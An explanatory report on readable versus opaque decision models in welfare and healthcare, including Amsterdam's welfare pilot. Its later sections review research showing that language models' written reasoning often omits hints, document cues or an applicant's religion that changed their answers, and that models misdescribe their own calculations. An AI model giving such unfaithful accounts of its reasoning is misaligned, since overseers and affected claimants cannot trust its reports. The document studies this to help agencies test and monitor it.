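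But matching COMPAS does not show that the list is as accurate as the best machine-learning model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin does cite other studies in which readable and standard methods predicted reoffending about equally well. Matching COMPAS also does not show that either tool is accurate enough for sentencing. Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published the formula. An agency that buys a readable model therefore also needs the right to see it.

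### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as benefit records, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared data. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose.

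The invented score for benefit claims shows why preparing the inputs matters. A weighted sum of the missed report, the income change and the address change cannot reproduce the score, because the first two facts add 0.5 only when they occur together. If an analyst adds a fourth input for "missed a report while income changed", the weighted sum reproduces it exactly and is still easy to read.

Without this kind of work, a simple model can be less accurate. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, logistic regression was a few percentage points less accurate than the tree-based models. The study was not designed to get the best possible result from a readable model, so the gap does not refute Rudin. But a buyer who simply replaces a complex model with a basic one might lose a similar amount of accuracy. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) cite a readable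 stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms, but they accept that readability sometimes reduces performance.

Readable models are harder to build for images and text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin acknowledges that deep neural networks perform much better on images, though she argues that designers can make them partly readable without losing accuracy. Leonelli objects that Rudin's advice dates from a time when buyers could still choose, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

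Leonelli's own proposal for benefit claims keeps the language model but limits it to reading a claimant's documents and extracting facts such as her income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of facts and the probabilities linking them, would then assess her eligibility. Experts would specify the network in advance, so she could dispute a particular link. Leonelli says that translating text reliably into the network's facts is still an unsolved problem. The claimant could at least compare the extracted income with her payslip.

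### The case for keeping an opaque model and explaining it

An opaque model with explanations makes most sense when it is clearly more accurate than any readable one. Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations, like every technology, can fail, but that people can still use them if they know what can go wrong. A doctor who sees that a model treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless, for example, has a reason to distrust that prediction. Developers can also use explanations to discard a medically implausible model before they pay for a clinical trial.

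Cinà and colleagues think that explanations of individual cases work better for health records than for images. A body mass index or glucose level has a clear meaning, so a doctor can consider whether it is a sensible reason. If a heat map highlights a kidney, she cannot tell whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. Even so, they recommend a simple readable model whenever one is possible, so their defence of explanations applies mainly where one is not.

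### Judging a model by its results

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, recommend rigorous validation instead, on the developer's own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to make a model safe and trustworthy. In one of their examples, a heat map for a pneumonia diagnosis covered much of one part of a lung. A doctor could not tell whether the model had used a sign of disease, the outline of the heart, or a quirk of the image with no medical meaning. They caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

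Supporters of this view point out that doctors already use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. *"Just" accuracy?* credits the philosopher London with the argument that accuracy, supported by evidence, matters most. The case is strongest when a later test can show whether the model was right, as a biopsy can for a suspected tumour. The hospital can then measure how many cancers the model misses, and in which patients. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi also wants doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

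But average performance does not help a person contest a particular decision. If a model is right about 95% of 10,000 claims, it is wrong about 500, and a claimant cannot tell from the 95% whether hers is one of them. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedure therefore requires explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources.

A defender of validation could offer the claimant a fresh decision by someone who never sees the score. This would be a good remedy for a wrongful refusal, but it would not show whether the model had selected her because of a clerical error or because changes of address were a proxy for nationality. If the decision is fully automated, an accuracy figure would also not satisfy the GDPR's right of access, because the Court of Justice requires an account of how the controller used her data.

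The results can also be misleading. An agency that investigates only flagged claims won't find errors in the others, so it must also check a random sample of those. If the recorded outcome is a caseworker's opinion, a model can score well by copying the caseworker's prejudices. Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials often study unrepresentative patients and go out of date. They see no need to choose between validating a model and understanding it. An agency should test the results of any model it buys, readable or not.

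How much explanation to demand may depend on what else is available. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of arguments about AI that supports medical decisions, found that some authors would demand more explanation when the consequences are more serious. Others would accept an opaque system where patients had no good alternative, such as in places with few specialists.

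### Weights that can change sign

A readable model always shows its own calculation, but people can still draw false conclusions from it. Suppose that in past claims the agency sent exactly one warning letter for every missed appointment. These two models then fit the past equally well:

Model A: score = 0.1 + 0.3 × missed appointments − 0.1 × letters

Model B: score = 0.1 − 0.1 × missed appointments + 0.3 × letters

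| Missed appointments | Letters | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A caseworker reading Model B would think that missing an appointment makes a claim less risky. The data do not support this, or the opposite claim about letters in Model A. They show only that a missed appointment and its letter together add 0.2. The models give different results when the agency forgets to send a letter, as in the last row.

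Real inputs are rarely correlated this perfectly, but strong correlation also makes weights unreliable. In a linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is r, the standard error of each weight is

1 / √(1 − r²)

times what it would be without the correlation. That is 3.2 times for a correlation of 0.95 and 7.1 times for 0.99. Retraining on another year's claims could then reverse a sign even if nothing about claimants had changed.

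The vendor can require that a missed appointment never lowers the score, and do the same for letters. This rules out both models, but it still allows weights of 0.2 and 0, 0 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.1, so a notice could name appointments, letters or both. It is better to use only one of the two inputs, or to report their effect as a pair.

### Equally good rules with different reasons

Rule lists can have the same problem, which is a form of model multiplicity. Suppose the agency has 1,000 past claims:

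| Missed report | Address change | Claims | Claims with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 80 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| No | No | 800 | 20 |

Three different rules for choosing claims to review are equally accurate on this data:

| Review the claim if there is | Needless reviews | Errors missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed report | 45 | 45 | 90 |
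| An address change | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Both | 20 | 70 | 90 |

A claimant with both facts goes to review under all three rules, but the reason on her notice depends on which rule the vendor chose. Each reason would be faithful to its rule.

CORELS can prove that no list scores better on its formula, but other lists may score just as well. The formula counts a needless review and a missed error as equally bad. An agency that thinks a needless review does more harm should choose the last rule. It should ask the vendor for any lists that performed about as well, and choose among them itself.

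### Labels that carry other information

Two designs are meant to make neural networks readable. A concept model first estimates features that people have named, such as "irregular earnings", then calculates its output from them. A prototype model compares parts of a new case with stored examples and shows the closest matches as the reasons for its output.

A model's estimate for a concept can contain information that the concept's label doesn't mention. Suppose a model uses bank statements to estimate whether claimants have irregular earnings, and reports that they do whenever the estimate is above 0.5. For claimants who have irregular earnings, the estimate is 0.9 if they live in temporary housing and 0.6 if they do not. The model is right about everyone's earnings, so it passes an accuracy test. But if the next step multiplies the estimate by 0.5, this concept adds 0.45 to the scores of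 those in temporary housing and 0.30 to the scores of the others. The difference of 0.15 comes from housing, but the explanation mentions only earnings.

Ordinary training can produce this effect if housing helps predict the outcome. A tester can look for it by replacing each estimate with a 0 or 1 and checking whether the differences between groups shrink. She can also try to predict housing from the estimates, using only claimants with the same pattern of earnings.

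A prototype shows which stored example resembles the new case but not in what respect. A patch of lung might match because of the shape of a shadow, or because both images came from a scanner that makes dark pictures. The doctor sees two similar shadows either way. Changing an image's brightness but not its shapes would help show whether the model used brightness or shape.

### Models that are too large to follow

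Rudin suggests that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endings. Rudin points out that each person's explanation can still be short when the set of rules is large. A claimant could follow the ten answers that led to their result, but an auditor who wanted to know how the tree treats everyone would need to understand all 1,024 endings.

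Rule lists become harder to read further down, because each rule applies only to people who met none of the earlier conditions. If the agency gives a claimant the twentieth rule as the reason for its decision, the full reason also includes that she met none of the conditions in the first nineteen.

### Amsterdam's readable welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare system Smart Check is a test of whether a readable model is enough to make a system fair. The city trained the model, an Explainable Boosting Machine, on 3,400 past investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

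The city still found bias when it tested the first version in 2022. Lighthouse Reports published figures that show how much the result depends on the measure:

| Measure | Without Dutch nationality | With Dutch nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

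The first two measures suggest bias against applicants without Dutch nationality, and the third suggests bias against Dutch nationals. The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the opposite for cases that had not needed it. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The city then stated in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

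In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It had hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, but the model flagged more people and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Gemeente.nu's *Amsterdam gestopt met AI-pilot voor bijstandsaanvragen* reports that only half of the flagged applications were suspect, and that the model relied on patterns that did not seem logical to people. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

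One of the city's conditions for success was that the model be free of bias in live use. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted perhaps another year of testing, but he accepted that the city could not definitely say the model did not discriminate. According to the Pulitzer Center report, the project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased too.

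Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports think a low threshold explains the extra investigations but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance alone could easily produce it.

Because the model was readable, the city could publish it, and reporters could see how it would score an invented applicant. But the city found the bias by counting errors in each group, which it could also have done with an opaque model. The pilot shows that a readable model can be unfair, though one pilot is not enough to tell whether readable models are usually fairer than opaque ones.

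### Readable language models

Developers have begun to apply the concept design to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with about eight billion weights. Near the end of its calculation, the model passes its results through a layer of concepts. The score for each possible next piece of text is then the sum of contributions from named concepts and an unlabelled remainder. The developers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion pieces of text with them.

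The model also partly solves the problem of replacing absent inputs. It learned to handle gaps by filling in hidden parts of texts during training, so a tester who hides a word to measure its effect is giving the model a familiar kind of input.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer imposed a small penalty that stayed the same as computing power increased. In the larger models, a larger share of the output came from the concepts. The finished model scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own measurements. The gap cannot be attributed to readability alone, because the other models also had more training.

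The sum is exact, but most of the calculation happens before it, so the design does not make the whole model readable. If "financial hardship" contributes most to a sentence about a claimant, an official still does not know how the network calculated that value from the claimant's letter. The concept might also carry information that its label does not describe, as in the example of irregular earnings. An agency would therefore have to test the concepts on its own documents before relying on them in a decision.

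### Asking for a comparison before buying

Rudin suggests two rules for governments. The stricter rule would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. An agency can adopt the weaker rule for its own purchases without a new law.

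Suppose the agency tests two models on past claims that contain 1,000 known overpayments, and lets each model select the same number of claims. The opaque model finds 620 overpayments and the readable model finds 600. If 70 were found only by the opaque model and 50 only by the readable one, the difference of 20 has a standard error of about √(70 + 50), or 11. If the two models were equally good at finding overpayments, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, so the agency should test more claims before it buys the opaque model for its extra accuracy. If the gap is real, the agency has to decide whether finding two more overpayments in every hundred is worth using a model that nobody can read.

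A readable model also has drawbacks. Rudin accepts that it can take more expertise and computing power to build, and that vendors may earn less from a formula anyone can copy. Agencies may also worry that claimants will game it. According to IBTimes UK, the DWP says some of its review criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Rudin argues that a well-designed score should be hard to game, because improving the score should mean improving what it measures. This argument works for a factor like paying off debts, but less well for a change of address, which a claimant can leave unreported. An agency worried about gaming can still use a readable model and limit who sees certain details, provided claimants and courts can see enough to check a decision.

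For scores calculated from benefit records, these arguments support starting with a readable model and making the vendor prove that a more complex one is worth using. A hospital buying a system to read X-rays may find no readable model that is good enough. It then has more reason to rely on validation, especially if doctors can confirm each result with another test before treating the patient.

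## Judging reasons written by a language model

A vendor may also offer a language model that reads a claimant's letters and bank statements, recommends whether to review her claim, and writes a paragraph of reasons. The reasons are easier to read than any attribution, but the model produces them the way it produces all its output. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text based on the text so far, picks one and repeats. The reasons can therefore be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its recommendation.

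*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced what happened inside Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. It combined ordinary addition with remembered patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, as children learn to do, and left out the patterns.

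Specialists also treat such text as a record of the model's calculation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved written reasoning, and found that 217 relied on that reasoning as an account of how a model works. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

### Justifications, chains of thought and logs

A vendor's screen may show three different things under a heading such as "reasoning". One is a justification that the model writes after its recommendation, so it cannot have produced that recommendation. If a caseworker asked the same model to defend the opposite recommendation, it would probably write an equally fluent paragraph.

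The chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. It can affect the answer because the model uses it as input. Other parts of the input can also affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Some products show only a summary of the chain of thought, which is also generated text.

A log of actions lists the searches the system ran, the documents it opened and the calculations it sent to other programs. Ordinary software can write this log as each event happens, without the language model. A buyer should ask which program writes each line on the screen, because a language model can generate a convincing list of searches that never took place.

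### The hint experiment

Researchers test a chain of thought by adding a cue whose effect they can measure. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the usual steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced it.
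4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The result is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. In one of their tests, every example in the prompt had its correct option in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position for the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the position and argued for whichever answer the model gave. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this ruled out the simple view that the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

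Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint and newer models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. Larger models were not clearly better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

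| What the hint claimed | Influenced cases | Reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

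The first two rows should worry a benefits agency most, because case files are full of earlier decisions and professional opinions.

The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. The choice of automated judge also affects the rate. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with one judge and 98.9% with another.

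Some answers may also be counted as influenced by the hint when they changed by chance. Suppose that adding any irrelevant sentence would switch 6% of answers, a third of them to the hinted option, which is 2% of all answers. If a model moved to the hinted option in 20% of cases, a tenth of those moves would have nothing to do with the hint, so there would be no reason for the written reasoning to mention it.

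The text users normally see is much less informative than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases, from 12 open-weight models, in which a hint influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. An agency that receives only the final answer and its justification would miss most of these influences.

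### Cues inside the case file

In a benefits system, most cues would come from retrieved documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested such cues on 15 open-weight models, including several released in 2026. They asked the models for views on questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. The prompt also contained evidence of the user's preference, either in the user's message or, with identical wording, in a document returned by a search tool.

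When a model's answer followed the preference, its chain of thought was less likely to state a decision to follow it if the evidence came from the tool. This was true of all 15 models, with gaps from 8 to 77 percentage points. The chain of thought was also less likely to state this decision when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when it had a summary.

A low rate of disclosure matters only if answers follow the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculate how often this happens silently:

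silent use = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states it)

Say half of a model's answers follow a cue, and 60% of those answers mention it in the reasoning when the cue is in a user's message, compared with 30% when it is in a retrieved document. The share of all answers that follow the cue without mentioning it is then 20% for the message and 35% for the document. In the experiment, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for documents than for messages.

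Telling the models to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often used the user's message without saying so.

Gema and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, score the transcripts for how far each answer had followed a preference. It scored an affected transcript higher than an unaffected one about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the chain of thought added at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

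These were questions of opinion, so the rates may not apply to benefit claims. But the result suggests that if an earlier caseworker's note calls a claimant "evasive", the model could follow that view without mentioning it. Both this study and Young's used open-weight models, and the closed models many vendors use could do better or worse.

### The same loan with a different religion

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions closer to an agency's work: loans, hiring and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one characteristic, and looked for cases where the decision changed but the model's reasoning did not cite that characteristic.

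Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejected application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approved one. Over 2,500 applications, it approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses.

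The applications were synthetic, and the changes, written by a language model, sometimes produced unlikely applicants. Only 67% of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, so some of the smaller ones may not be real. The statistical evidence for the loan result is much stronger.

An agency can run the same test without seeing inside the model. Suppose it changes only the nationality in 1,000 past claims and gives the model both versions of each. In 60 pairs the model recommends a review only for the foreign national, and in 30 only for the citizen. Random variation alone should produce about as many of each. The difference of 30 has a standard error of about √(60 + 30), or 9.5, so chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.2% of the time. Officials can then read the reasons in those 90 pairs and count how many mention nationality.

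### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

A caseworker might ask the model for a counterfactual explanation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether seven models could give correct ones. The models did three small tasks, predicting income, house prices and heart disease from two to four inputs. The researchers ran each model on every possible combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would have altered each answer.

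When the researchers asked only for a change that would alter the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave a change that worked, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of answers were the smallest change that would have worked.

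When the researchers asked for the smallest change, many answers no longer worked. On the income task, the share that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, 14.9% of answers to this request were exactly right.

In a benefits office, both kinds of error would mislead a claimant. Suppose a model recommends reviewing a woman with savings of £9,000, but would not if her savings were £8,500 or less. Telling her that savings of £1,000 would have avoided the review is true but hides how close she was to the threshold, while telling her that £8,900 would have been enough is false.

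Unstable decisions do not explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded one model's income task 50 times, and 91.4% of the changes that had failed also failed under every rewording. They suggest that training does not reward models for learning to predict their own behaviour. One model's chain of thought referred to the decision as if another system had made it.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results for large models. They asked each of ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that its own classification of them would change. Each doubling in model size raised the share of successful edits by 12 percentage points. The study did not check whether a smaller edit would have worked, so the large models might still have changed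 more than they needed to.

Having the models identify the key evidence before editing made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but they changed the classification less often.

Anyone who checks a model's answer about what change to a case would alter its recommendation should run the altered case in a new session. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that the original answer and the request for a change, if left in the conversation, strongly affected the model's next prediction. Instead of asking the model, the agency can also have ordinary search software try different values until the recommendation changes.

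### When the written reasoning is informative

Most of the evidence against trusting chains of thought comes from tests with hints that a model can use without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports tests with harder hints. METR gave three models maths problems that they could not solve on their own, along with hints to the answers. Some hints were puzzles that the model had to work through in writing before it could use them.

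In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Doing either was enough, which is a looser standard than in the hint experiments, which require a mention. METR also used a prompt designed to make the models use the clues, and this may have made mentions more common.

A second model that read the reasoning detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, including nearly all of those with easy clues. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. That false positive rate would be a problem where few recommendations depend on an improper cue. If 100 of 10,000 did, the detector would find about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

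*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because no short text can include everything that affected an answer. This is a fair objection to using the hint rates as a general measure of faithfulness, but it helps a claimant much less if the text omits the factor that changed her result.

Clear failures also seem less common when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for illogical shortcuts in answers to hard maths questions. People confirmed them in answers to 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 of 114 when it used extended reasoning, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. But readers can spot a false step in a proof more easily than an omitted influence, which leaves no visible error. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found ordinary cases in which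 the chain of thought contained no false claim but left out important parts of the decision.

A model probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning to do most of a benefit or sentencing assessment, although this is an inference from experiments that used exam questions, puzzles and invented applications instead of real cases. A model can form an impression of risk from a nationality, a neighbourhood or someone else's opinion without any intermediate steps, and most files contain enough facts to justify either result. This happened with the loan applications. Some parts of an assessment do need several steps, such as averaging irregular earnings over six months or calculating a prisoner's credit for time already served. An official can check those steps with a calculator, whatever happened inside the model.

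An agency can check whether a model needs written reasoning for the agency's task by running it on past claims with and without a chain of thought. If the recommendations hardly change, the model does not need the written reasoning, and the agency has little reason to assume that it contains the deciding factors. Even if they change, the reasoning may be incomplete, since *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many leading models became more accurate when given meaningless filler text.

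*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a further test, in which the tester puts an error into the reasoning and lets the model continue from there. If the recommendation stays the same after the tester changes monthly earnings from £900 to £1,900, it probably did not depend on that line. The buyer may need the vendor's help to run this test, because users of some closed models cannot supply the start of a response.

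### What an official can rely on

An official can check some of what a language model writes against the claimant's file or by running the model again:

| Statement on the screen | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The April bank statement shows savings of £18,200 | Open the statement |
| Her earnings averaged £940 a month | Recalculate the average from her payslips |
| The system searched the address register | Read the log written by the search software |
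| Savings of £8,500 would have avoided a review | Run the altered claim in a new session |
| The recommendation gave no weight to her nationality | Nothing in the file can confirm this |

To test the model's statement that nationality did not affect its recommendation, the agency can change the nationality and run the claim again several times. If the recommendation changes consistently, the statement is false. If it stays the same, nationality probably did not decide this claim, but the evidence for that is the test, not the model's statement.

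A log can prove that the system opened a document but not that the document affected the recommendation. The tester can check for an effect by removing the document and running the claim again. The log is most useful for finding what the chain of thought leaves out. If it shows that the system retrieved the note calling the claimant "evasive", an official knows to test for the note's influence even though the chain of thought never mentions it.

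The agency should not leave source checking to another language model. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model set-ups on legal citations. On the harder cases, the set-ups missed between 17% and 48% of the citations they were meant to flag. They also wrongly flagged between 5% and 52% of the others.

A caseworker who has checked the facts can use them in a decision, but she should write her own reasons. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* argues similarly that when US agencies choose between contractors, a model's reasoning text is probably no substitute for the documented, independent judgment that purchasing rules require.

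This protects the decision but not the earlier selection of the claim for review. If a language model made that selection, the caseworker can confirm that the savings exist, but she cannot tell the claimant why the model chose the claim. Where the GDPR's right of access covers the selection, the Court of Justice requires the agency to explain what it "actually applied", and the agency would struggle to do so. That is a good reason to use the language model only to find and extract facts, as Leonelli proposes, and to select claims with rules that people can read.

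## Testing the explanation on the people who will use it

Even a stable explanation that accurately describes the model can make a caseworker's decisions worse. An agency can find this out only by watching people use the explanation. The test is whether caseworkers accept the system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones more often with the explanation than without it.

### Trust can rise while accuracy falls

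Suppose caseworkers judge 1,000 past claims. The system classified 800 of them correctly and 200 wrongly. A caseworker who rejects the system's output makes the opposite decision.

| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 700 of 800 | 730 of 800 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 80 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Agreement with the system | 78% | 86% |
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
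| Right decisions | 82% | 80% |

With the explanation, caseworkers accepted 30 more correct outputs but also 50 more wrong ones, so they made 20 fewer right decisions. Their accuracy was 80%, no better than the system would have achieved alone. The explanation would still do well in a user survey, because trust and agreement both rose.

The result also depends on how often the system is right. If a is the share of its outputs that are correct, then

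change in accuracy = a × (rise in acceptance of correct outputs) − (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong outputs)

In the example, the rises are 3.75 and 25 percentage points, so accuracy changes by 0.8 × 3.75 − 0.2 × 25, or −2 points. If the system were right 95% of the time and caseworkers behaved the same way, accuracy would rise by about 2.3 points. A vendor's accuracy figure from another customer may therefore not apply to the agency's own claims, so the agency should ask for both acceptance rates. It should also separate the two kinds of wrong output, because accepting a wrong flag puts a claimant through a needless review, while accepting a wrong all-clear lets an overpayment continue.

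Some trials cannot detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations. But all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct, so a participant who followed it blindly would have got every case right. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

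A similar problem affects studies in which the system is much more accurate than its users, because anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them to recognise a mistake. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier studies in which people did better with a system that gave explanations than they did alone. In all eight, the system did better still on its own. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system, but the system alone was right 87% of the time.

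Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed each version of the experiment. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, a task on which the system was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the system was right 65% of the time. One group worked alone, another saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation.

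For the reviews, most of the explanations were words that LIME had identified as important. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the system also highlighted words supporting its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing the confidence on any of the three tasks.

The averages hid two opposite effects on the beer reviews and the logic questions. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy on the system's mistakes by 5%. Most people working alone could see those mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed them learned to rely on the system less.

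The logic questions are the closest match to a caseworker reading reasons written by a language model. No software could produce reasonable explanations for these questions, so a researcher wrote a short supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. People who read a fluent argument for a wrong answer were more likely to choose that answer.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for the second most likely answer when the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then work out the right answer.

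Technical training does not seem to remove the problem. Bansal and colleagues cite 2020 research by Kaur and colleagues in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model makes mistakes easier to see. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, which was a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the result. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

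In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its weights, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median. This finding comes from a single invented apartment, but people who saw the weights also made worse estimates for another unusual apartment, a real one with two bathrooms.

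The other two experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, participants estimated every price before seeing the model. Those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the displays almost disappeared.

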